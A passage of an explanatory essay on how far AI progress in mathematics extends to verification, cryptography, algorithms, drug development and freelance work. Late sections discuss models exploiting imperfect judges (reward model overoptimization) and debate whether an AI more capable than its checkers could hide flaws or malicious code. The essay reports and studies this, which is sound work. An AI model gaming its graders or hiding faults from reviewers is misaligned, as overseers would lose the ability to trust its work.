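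There is little record of AI inventing important concepts by late 2026. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, although he knew of nothing that would prevent one from doing so. He cited a study by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, which found that language models' research ideas covered a narrower range than those in human papers and more often connected or combined existing work. Claude's use of theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros may be the closest to an exception. The construction was new, but people had posed the problem and had already used the strategy elsewhere.

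Finding connections could still be very valuable. The Langlands programme is a broad search for links between distant areas of mathematics, like the link that led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Sanderson expects much of AI's most useful work over the next five years to be finding such connections, with people helping to decide which ones matter. He doubts that any benchmark will show when AI has become good at choosing what to study. He expects to hear it from mathematicians, when they start saying that talking to a model helped them choose their research field.

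## Problems outside mathematics that have an exact check

Several problems in computing also have a check that accepts only right answers. A computer can confirm that a proof about a program is valid, that two numbers multiply to give a third, or that one program runs faster than another. AI has advanced about as fast on some of these problems as in mathematics, but it has made only small gains on others. This suggests that an exact check is not enough to make returns to skill steep.

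### Software proved correct

Programmers mostly look for mistakes by testing. In fuzzing, a computer runs a program on millions of partly random inputs and records any crashes. Fuzzing can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none, because some inputs always remain untried. In formal verification, a proof assistant checks a proof that the code meets its specification, such as "this program never crashes", for every input.

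Such proofs used to take years. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) says that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make this work far cheaper, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model produces and the model can then try again.

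Less than a year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which took a few weeks. It started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass inputs to a library. Each test's expected outcome became a specification, Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof and says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

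EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions. There are 239 test programs in all, and the proof for any one of them has these limits:

| The proof covers | It does not cover |
|---|---|
| One test program, which uses the library in a particular way | Other ways of using the library |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
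| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks written into the program) | Wrong answers that no assertion catches |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for other processors |
| A program that does one thing at a time, with the library built in and a fixed amount of memory | Programs that run several threads at once or load the library separately |
| Formal models of the processor and of Linux | Faulty hardware, or mistakes in the models |

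Within these limits the guarantee is very strong. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But a library that turned every photograph into a black square without crashing would also pass, unless an assertion in the test checked the picture.

Each type of processor also needs its own proof, because it runs different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", then describes a first proof for x86 and why it was harder. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

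The comparison with seL4 therefore exaggerates the gain somewhat. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, which is much more than never crashing. Claude has produced some proofs of this stronger kind, but for smaller targets. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. On 1.7 million random programs, the new interpreter agreed with the standard one in 99.95 per cent of cases. They disagreed on about 850 programs, all in known unusual cases, even though the proof was valid.

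Google DeepMind has applied the same approach to the encrypted messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core protections down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messages, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

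Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler that experts had examined closely for years, had bugs. Keles adds that some parts of a program have no precise standard of correctness, such as a user interface, which depends largely on taste, although a database does have one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Their company sells help with that decision, but the evidence so far supports them. AI has advanced fastest on properties such as "never crashes", which take one line to state and apply to almost any program.

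### Codes and ciphers

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a number with 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits (binary digits; Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). This broke a factoring record that had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, each 135 digits long, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

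Neither record required new mathematics. The best known method for numbers of this size, the general number field sieve, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This formula gives a rough idea of how much harder longer numbers are:

| Number | Size | Computing needed, if RSA-896 takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-250, factored in 2020 | 829 bits | 0.15 |
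| RSA-260, factored on 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | 0.39 |
| RSA-896, factored on 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | 1 |
| An old-fashioned RSA key | 1,024 bits | 30 |
| A standard modern RSA key | 2,048 bits | 35 billion |

Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or some 1,100 GPUs working at once. Many of them would otherwise have been idle, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Factoring a 2,048-bit key with the same software would take about a trillion GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, attributes the records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical break.

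Old 1,024-bit keys are much more vulnerable. At 30 times the computation needed for RSA-896, factoring one would take about 900 GPU-years, or ten months on the same number of GPUs. AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have since found methods that need less computation to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

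Checking the factors does not show how someone found them. The day after Lu's announcement, Hall (2026), in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, thought Lu had probably not used AI and had tried primes one after another. That search could not have worked, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. A later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents. The check can also prove that a key is broken, but no similar calculation can prove that a key is safe.

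The second half of that problem is clearest in lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding a grid point very close to the origin. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model, with Lean-checked proofs. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) explains that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

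The attack is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial function, n raised to the power log n, gives about 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000, whereas an exponential method with 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰¹. Real systems may still be safe, because they may use different lattices or be large enough to resist the attack. Lean could not settle whether they are safe, so the question went to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) concluded that the attack does not break the American standards for lattice encryption and signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to move to the new standards.

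### New algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Computer scientists judge one by proving that it always gives the right answer and by working out how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. A proof assistant can check both. The analysis of step counts usually ignores constant factors, so a method that takes 5n steps and one that takes 5,000n steps both count as "linear", meaning proportional to n.

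The Fourier transform is one of the most heavily used calculations in computing. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about n log n steps for a signal of n measurements. OpenAI improved on this very slightly in its October release. On 24 November, the company showed that in a standard model of computing, where each step combines two numbers, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do substantially better. Andreas Maier describes the result, which has a proof in Lean, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (December 2026).

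For a signal with about a million measurements, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be up to 4.5 times as fast if the ignored constants were the same. If its constant were 10 times as large, it would be faster than the old method only when √(log n) exceeded 10. That requires more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) measurements, far more than all the world's computers could store. The factor of 10 is only an illustration, but new methods of this kind are often much more complicated than the ones they beat, and real computers also take time to move data in and out of memory.

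The other celebrated result concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect some towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the price of every possible link. A simple method is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive and build each one that joins two towns not yet connected. Sorting the links takes most of the time. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method that needs about m × α steps for m links, where α grows with the size of the network, but so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist.

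For decades nobody knew whether a method without random choices could remove this factor. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified those ideas. The result is a major theoretical advance, but in practice it removes a factor of at most 4 from a method that was already too complicated to be worth using. Only the constant factor can still be improved, since any method has to read the price of every link at least once.

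### Security flaws

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush. They used AI agents to collect public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and optimisation, to see whether AI had made such discoveries more frequent. METR warns that the data probably still contains some mistakes.

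Reported security flaws showed the clearest rise, and a program's developers can usually confirm these flaws by reproducing them. The table's last column assumes that reports continued at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
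| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI received credit for 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but for only 11 per cent of those in Firefox and 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. People may often use AI without crediting it. They may also have searched harder by ordinary methods because they feared what AI would find.

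A count of flaws doesn't show how much they matter. METR found that the more serious categories generally grew more slowly. It also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of recorded flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by 10 per cent. Attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up. The count also doesn't show how many flaws are left, which determines how long the surge can last.

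### Mathematics and optimisation compared

METR reported that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though this was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but paper counts don't directly measure discoveries. AI had helped to solve three of the problems on five long-standing lists in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had included in a list of 18 problems for the next century. The other two came from Ben Green's list of 100 problems, of which people had previously solved just under two a year. Solutions to the Erdős problems also seemed to be coming faster, but the dates of many of them are unreliable.

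This part of the comparison was soon outdated. In August METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, and by the end of November AI had solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Both are also on Smale's list. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved within six months. Together, these results make the acceleration in mathematics look sharp as well.

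Optimisation means improving a measurable result, such as a program's speed. METR followed seven records and found no clear acceleration in any of them:

| Record | Progress | AI's part up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | About 700 times faster since 2019 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Previous record of 2.59 seconds cut by about 23 per cent | Set the latest accepted record |
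| Compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text (Hutter Prize) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its last four yearly versions | None credited |
| Best solutions to a public library of such problems (MIPLIB) | Most improvements came in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One patch that made the program 0.6 per cent faster |
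| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 steps. The best known method takes about n^2.3713, and researchers compete to lower the exponent.

Since August, AI has achieved further results in optimisation outside these seven records. The factoring records of September came from faster software. In the same month, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that, in just under four weeks, an internal model had made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times as fast on average. The new algorithms for Fourier transforms and spanning trees followed in the autumn.

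### Easy to check, hard to improve

Most of the seven records are easy to check numerically. A computer can time a training run, measure a compressed file or have two chess programs play each other 20,000 times. The checks aren't perfect. One claimed record for the image classifier, 1.828 seconds, may have relied on a loophole in the rules and has not been accepted. But these checks are at least as quick as checking a long proof, and like AlphaEvolve's checks they give a score that can guide a search. So even if verifier's law is correct about how easily AI learns a task, a good check does not by itself make returns to skill steep.

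A likely reason is that some results are already close to the best possible. If a program takes 10 seconds and no program could do the job in less than 9, even the best possible programmer can make it at most 11 per cent faster. A programmer of ordinary skill could gain far more on a neglected program that takes 10 seconds but could take 1. The speed of both programs is equally easy to check.

The pattern of gains fits this explanation fairly well. Biology programs and factoring software probably had a lot of room for improvement, because scientists who write biology programs usually care more about accurate predictions than about speed, and the existing factoring software did not make full use of GPUs. By contrast, specialists have worked on planning software for decades. METR cites a 2013 review that says some of these programs had roughly doubled in speed every year, whereas Gurobi gained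 only 40 per cent over its last four versions combined. The matrix exponent fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990 and has hardly moved since. Progress on both had slowed well before AI could have made a difference.

The remaining records fit less well. Stockfish has improved at a steady rate for 13 years with no sign of a limit. Matrix multiplication may also be far from its limit, because the only proven lower bound on its exponent is 2, which follows from having to write down the n² entries of the answer. If an exponent of 2 is possible, there is enormous room for improvement, but neither people nor AI have found a way to use it. Steep returns therefore require both room for improvement and that a small gain in skill be enough to find some of the improvement.

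In factoring, extra skill may bring small gains for a long time and then a very large one. The formula for the number field sieve implies that software ten times as fast can factor a number only about 85 bits longer in the same time. Better engineering can keep adding bits at that rate without ever threatening a 2,048-bit key. A fundamentally better method might break such keys at once, and nobody has proved that none exists.

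METR gives four possible reasons why some fields accelerated more than others: people spend more on AI in some fields, some problems are harder for models, companies keep some discoveries secret, and some records are poor measures of progress.

Spending must explain part of the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody is known to have spent anything similar on chess programs. The single patch to Stockfish suggests that few people have seriously tried AI there, so that record is weak evidence of what AI could do. The nanoGPT record is a better test. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who observed that people had spent a great many tokens on it with little result. Heavy spending doesn't seem to be necessary either, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that they had improved the best known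 result on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. However, nobody has published the spending behind each of METR's records, so a proper comparison isn't possible.

Secrecy is most plausible for methods of training AI, which are valuable to competitors. Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing advanced language models. The improvements companies have announced are modest. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent, and OpenAI reported that one of its models helped make text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Larger gains may remain secret. But secrecy is an unlikely explanation for the lack of progress in chess or text compression, where a company would gain publicity from a record and reveal little. It is too early to tell for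 Gurobi, because METR's figures stop at the 2025 version.

Differences in training may also matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of four measures of AI ability. That measure is based on a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The evidence is weak because there is only about a year of results before the release of the models that might have caused an acceleration, but it suggests that models improve unevenly even among tasks that a computer can score.

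The records also measure different things. The count of flaws found in Firefox rises by a hundred if a hundred people each find a different one, whether or not any was hard to find, so it can surge when AI makes ordinary skill widely available. An optimisation record, such as the speed of a chess program, improves only when somebody does better than everyone before, so it improves just once if a hundred people find the same speedup.

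An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving one model the same budget to speed up two programs of similar size, one that experts have refined for years and one that nobody has tried to speed up. If the gains were about equal, differences in spending would be the likelier reason for METR's results. If the model improved the second program much more, the likelier reason would be the distance from the best possible result.

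## Problems whose answers are slow, costly or disputed to check

Many valuable problems have no exact check. Researchers have to give a drug to patients to find out whether it works. Whether an animation is good enough is a matter of judgement. A program is secure only if it withstands every possible attack, including any that exploits a weakness its author has hidden. Greater skill can still bring large gains on such problems, but each obstacle to checking limits those gains in a different way.

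### Answers that depend on experiments

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that this took about 18 months. The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021, and the company announced its first results on how well the drug worked in patients three years later.

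| Stage | Approximate time | What more intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | 18 months | Most of it, except making and testing samples |
| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | 9 months | Planning and paperwork, but not the time that side effects take to appear |
| Trials in healthy volunteers and then in patients | 36 months | Planning, recruitment and analysis, but not the treatment itself |

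If the design stage had taken no time, the whole process would have taken 45 months instead of 63, which is 1.4 times as fast.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. It was still uncertain whether the drug works, because each group had only 17 or 18 people, the margins of error overlapped, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. A drug normally needs a much larger trial before regulators approve it.

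Better design can also make trials smaller. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of significance, researchers need about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average effect and σ is the standard deviation among patients. If the effect is half a standard deviation, each group needs 64 patients. If a better drug doubles the effect, 16 are enough. Amodei makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. Some waiting is unavoidable, however. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

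Scientists in many fields report having more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, writes that the survey may include too many frequent AI users because it recruited people through online panels.

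Discovery can continue while the backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test them all, and now has 20 and tests 15, its backlog grows by five a month even though it tests 50% more ideas than before. The extra ideas may also be worse. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not examine their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering.

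Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time on checking, though most of the gain may remain. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share. Codreanu points out that in physical fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment. He expects AI to speed up discovery more in computational fields, where researchers can propose and test ideas entirely on a computer.

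Scientists also seem to use AI mostly for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps people at the laboratory bench. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. A core set of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late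 2026.

### When intelligence runs short of complements

Patients, laboratory time and trained staff are complements to intelligence. Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines operate at limited speeds. Data may be scarce, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, ethics and people's habits prevent some actions and delay others. Physical laws set limits that intelligence cannot change.

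Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this idea into an economic model. Output Y depends on a physical input P, such as machines and manual labour, and an intelligence input I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical input, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and as I grows without limit, I^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling. The harmonic mean in Jones's model of research is the case where ρ = −1.

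Kording and Marinescu's main example uses τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67. The table shows output for these values and for other values of ρ when the physical input stays at 1 and output starts at 1.

| Intelligence increases by a factor of | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.67 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33 | 56 |
| any amount, without limit | 5 | 11 | 9.8 million | no limit |

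In the main example, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, and the next only doubles it. But Kording and Marinescu also try ρ = −0.1, which makes the ceiling so high that it hardly matters. Nobody has measured ρ directly, so they take it from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, and they choose τ for illustration. The ceiling of 11 therefore illustrates how returns could saturate and is not a forecast.

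The historical evidence they offer is also indirect. For example, research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 per cent a year even though scientists' computers have kept improving. A shortage of physical inputs could explain this, but so could scientists making the easiest discoveries first.

The main objection to the model is that it holds physical input fixed, although intelligence can help produce more of it. In the main example, if a hundredfold increase in intelligence also leads to better factories and robots, so that physical input grows tenfold, output rises 44-fold instead of 8.7-fold. Kording and Marinescu reply that physical equipment improves slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, whereas the price of a given AI task was halving about every six months. This makes saturation more likely in the short run than in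 the long run. Amodei likewise expects shortages of other inputs to limit intelligence at first, but thinks it will increasingly be used to work around these limits, though not around physical laws.

Intelligence can also make better use of the scarce resources it depends on. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, each test takes a month, and a test can be run on a mixture. Testing the compounds separately could take up to 999 tests. A cleverer method is to number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and test one mixture for each digit. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The right compound's number has a 1 in each position where the mixture kills the bacterium and a 0 in the rest. All ten tests can run at once, so the search takes a month.

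But if all 1,000 compounds are equally likely to be the right one, no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because it takes ten yes-or-no results to tell them apart. Someone who knew enough chemistry to rule out most of the compounds beforehand would need fewer tests, but the remaining ones would still take a month.

Simulators replace an experiment with a calculation. Bellemare and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller on simulated winds. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, it kept real balloons near their targets better than the existing controller did.

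A simulator is only useful where it resembles the world, and programs trained in one often exploit the differences. Lehman and colleagues (2018) collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to evolve to walk, but the creatures evolved to be very tall and covered the distance by falling over. Biology often lacks the data to build good simulators. Automated laboratories could supply more, but the Stanford scientist James Zou tells Hall that they can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

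### Work that people have to judge

Much professional work is judged by whether a client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can meet this standard, using 240 freelance projects that include animations, building designs, games and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633.

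An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then independently compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good, and the majority judgment is final.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. AI can therefore improve very quickly at work that has no exact check.

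Part of the improvement may come from fixing faults that a simple program could detect. In the first round, 18 per cent of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete. Some videos were eight seconds long when the brief asked for eight minutes. But poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 46 per cent of submissions, and an agent can't reach 41 per cent just by submitting complete files, because the work must also look professional.

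The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time in the first round, but nearly all the work was failing, and two judges who each accepted 3 per cent of submissions at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore little evidence that judges can agree on work that is nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex, though more experienced judges with more time could offset this. When judges had to say which of two AI submissions was better, or that they were equal, they agreed only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

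The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or managing a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. So it shows how AI performs when people must judge the quality of its work, but not when they must also wait for the results.

### Training with imperfect judges

Judging one of these projects took 11 minutes on average, so three judgements take about a fiftieth of the time the freelancer needed to do the project. But training can involve millions of attempts, and one person would need about 95 working years to judge a million projects once each. Developers therefore look for ways to automate the judging.

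One way to grade answers that are hard to check is to write a scoring guide that breaks quality into points that are easier to check. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model decides which criteria each answer meets. This makes medical advice quick to score, but the score does not measure whether a patient who followed the advice would recover.

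Scoring guides work less well when quality is hard to describe. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed guides for each freelance project but found them inadequate, particularly for design. A submission could meet every item in its guide and still fall below professional standards, so they asked people to judge the work as a whole.

Another way to check such answers is to have an AI model make the overall judgement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first.

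Such biases do limited harm when a judge only compares finished models. They matter more in training, which amplifies them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then generated many answers to each question, kept the one that the imitation scored highest, and looked up the original model's score for it. The original's score followed the formula

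R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has shifted the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the imitation. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, although the imitation's score continues to rise. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than they were without any selection. Larger imitations, and those trained on more examples, allowed more improvement before the decline.

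An imperfect judge can therefore support progress, but only up to a point. Developers can go further by improving the judge as the model improves, as DeepSeek did with its graders for written proofs. Better judgement also helps an AI agent while it works. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the early failures to agents that could not tell whether their own work was correct, especially when it involved images, sound or interaction. An agent that notices a house looks different in two of its drawings can correct them before submitting them.

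### Claims that cover every case

A model that learns to exploit its judge produces work that looks better than it is. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking work is not generally easier than producing it, which would weaken some people's hope of catching such exploits. He thinks people believe checking is easier because they look mainly at problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

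His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy; a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking is harder than writing because the checker must handle any program submitted, including one written to deceive, while the writer needs only one that halts.

Several commenters reply that the checker doesn't have to handle every case. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for another. For instance, they could accept only programs with no loops or recursion. This would reject many good programs, but it would leave some that anyone can see will halt.

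Another reply is that the author should supply a proof. One commenter gives the example of a large number that is the product of exactly two primes, which is very hard to recognise unless the author provides the primes. Lean's kernel likewise only checks the proof it is given. Requiring a proof seems the best answer to the halting example, but it works only when someone can state precisely what the author has to prove.

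Wentworth's argument is stronger when no proof is available and the author may be dishonest. Asking for another attempt doesn't help if the first one looks fine but has a hidden fault. He argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. He adds that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

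A commenter responds that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. One AI could search another's work for flaws, and people would only need to check the ones it reported. But this cannot show that no flaws remain. If a program has ten flaws and the search has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, it finds all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent chance of being caught may deter fraud, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the search missed.

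They also disagree about how common undetectable deception is. Wentworth points out that people would mostly fail to notice it, so the lack of known examples proves little. The commenter replies that software allows a fair test, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the program. He looked at some entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. But people wrote those entries, so they are weak evidence about what an AI more capable than its judges could hide.

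Engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what people may submit. Another commenter gives the example of websites that let users format their comments with a few simple symbols but not with HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain harmful code that is hard to detect. The symbols leave little room for such code, so the website no longer has to decide whether an arbitrary piece of HTML is safe, though users have less control over how their comments look.

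## Whether success in mathematics predicts success elsewhere

People who expect AI's success in mathematics to spread to other fields usually rely on three premises:

1. AI has become very skilled at mathematics.
2. This skill is general, or it carries over to other kinds of work.
3. Other important fields reward the skill about as steeply as mathematics does.

If all three are true, large effects elsewhere should follow. But each may be only partly true, and the reductions compound. If half of a gain in mathematical skill carries over to medicine, for example, and returns there are half as steep as in mathematics, the effect on medicine will be a quarter as large.

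### What the mathematical results say about AI's abilities

Three years before their 2026 conversation, Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson thought a gold medal would be just another benchmark, and he was right. He explains that contestants can train for many Olympiad problems, and that by 2024 a program could solve the geometry problems by brute force within seconds.

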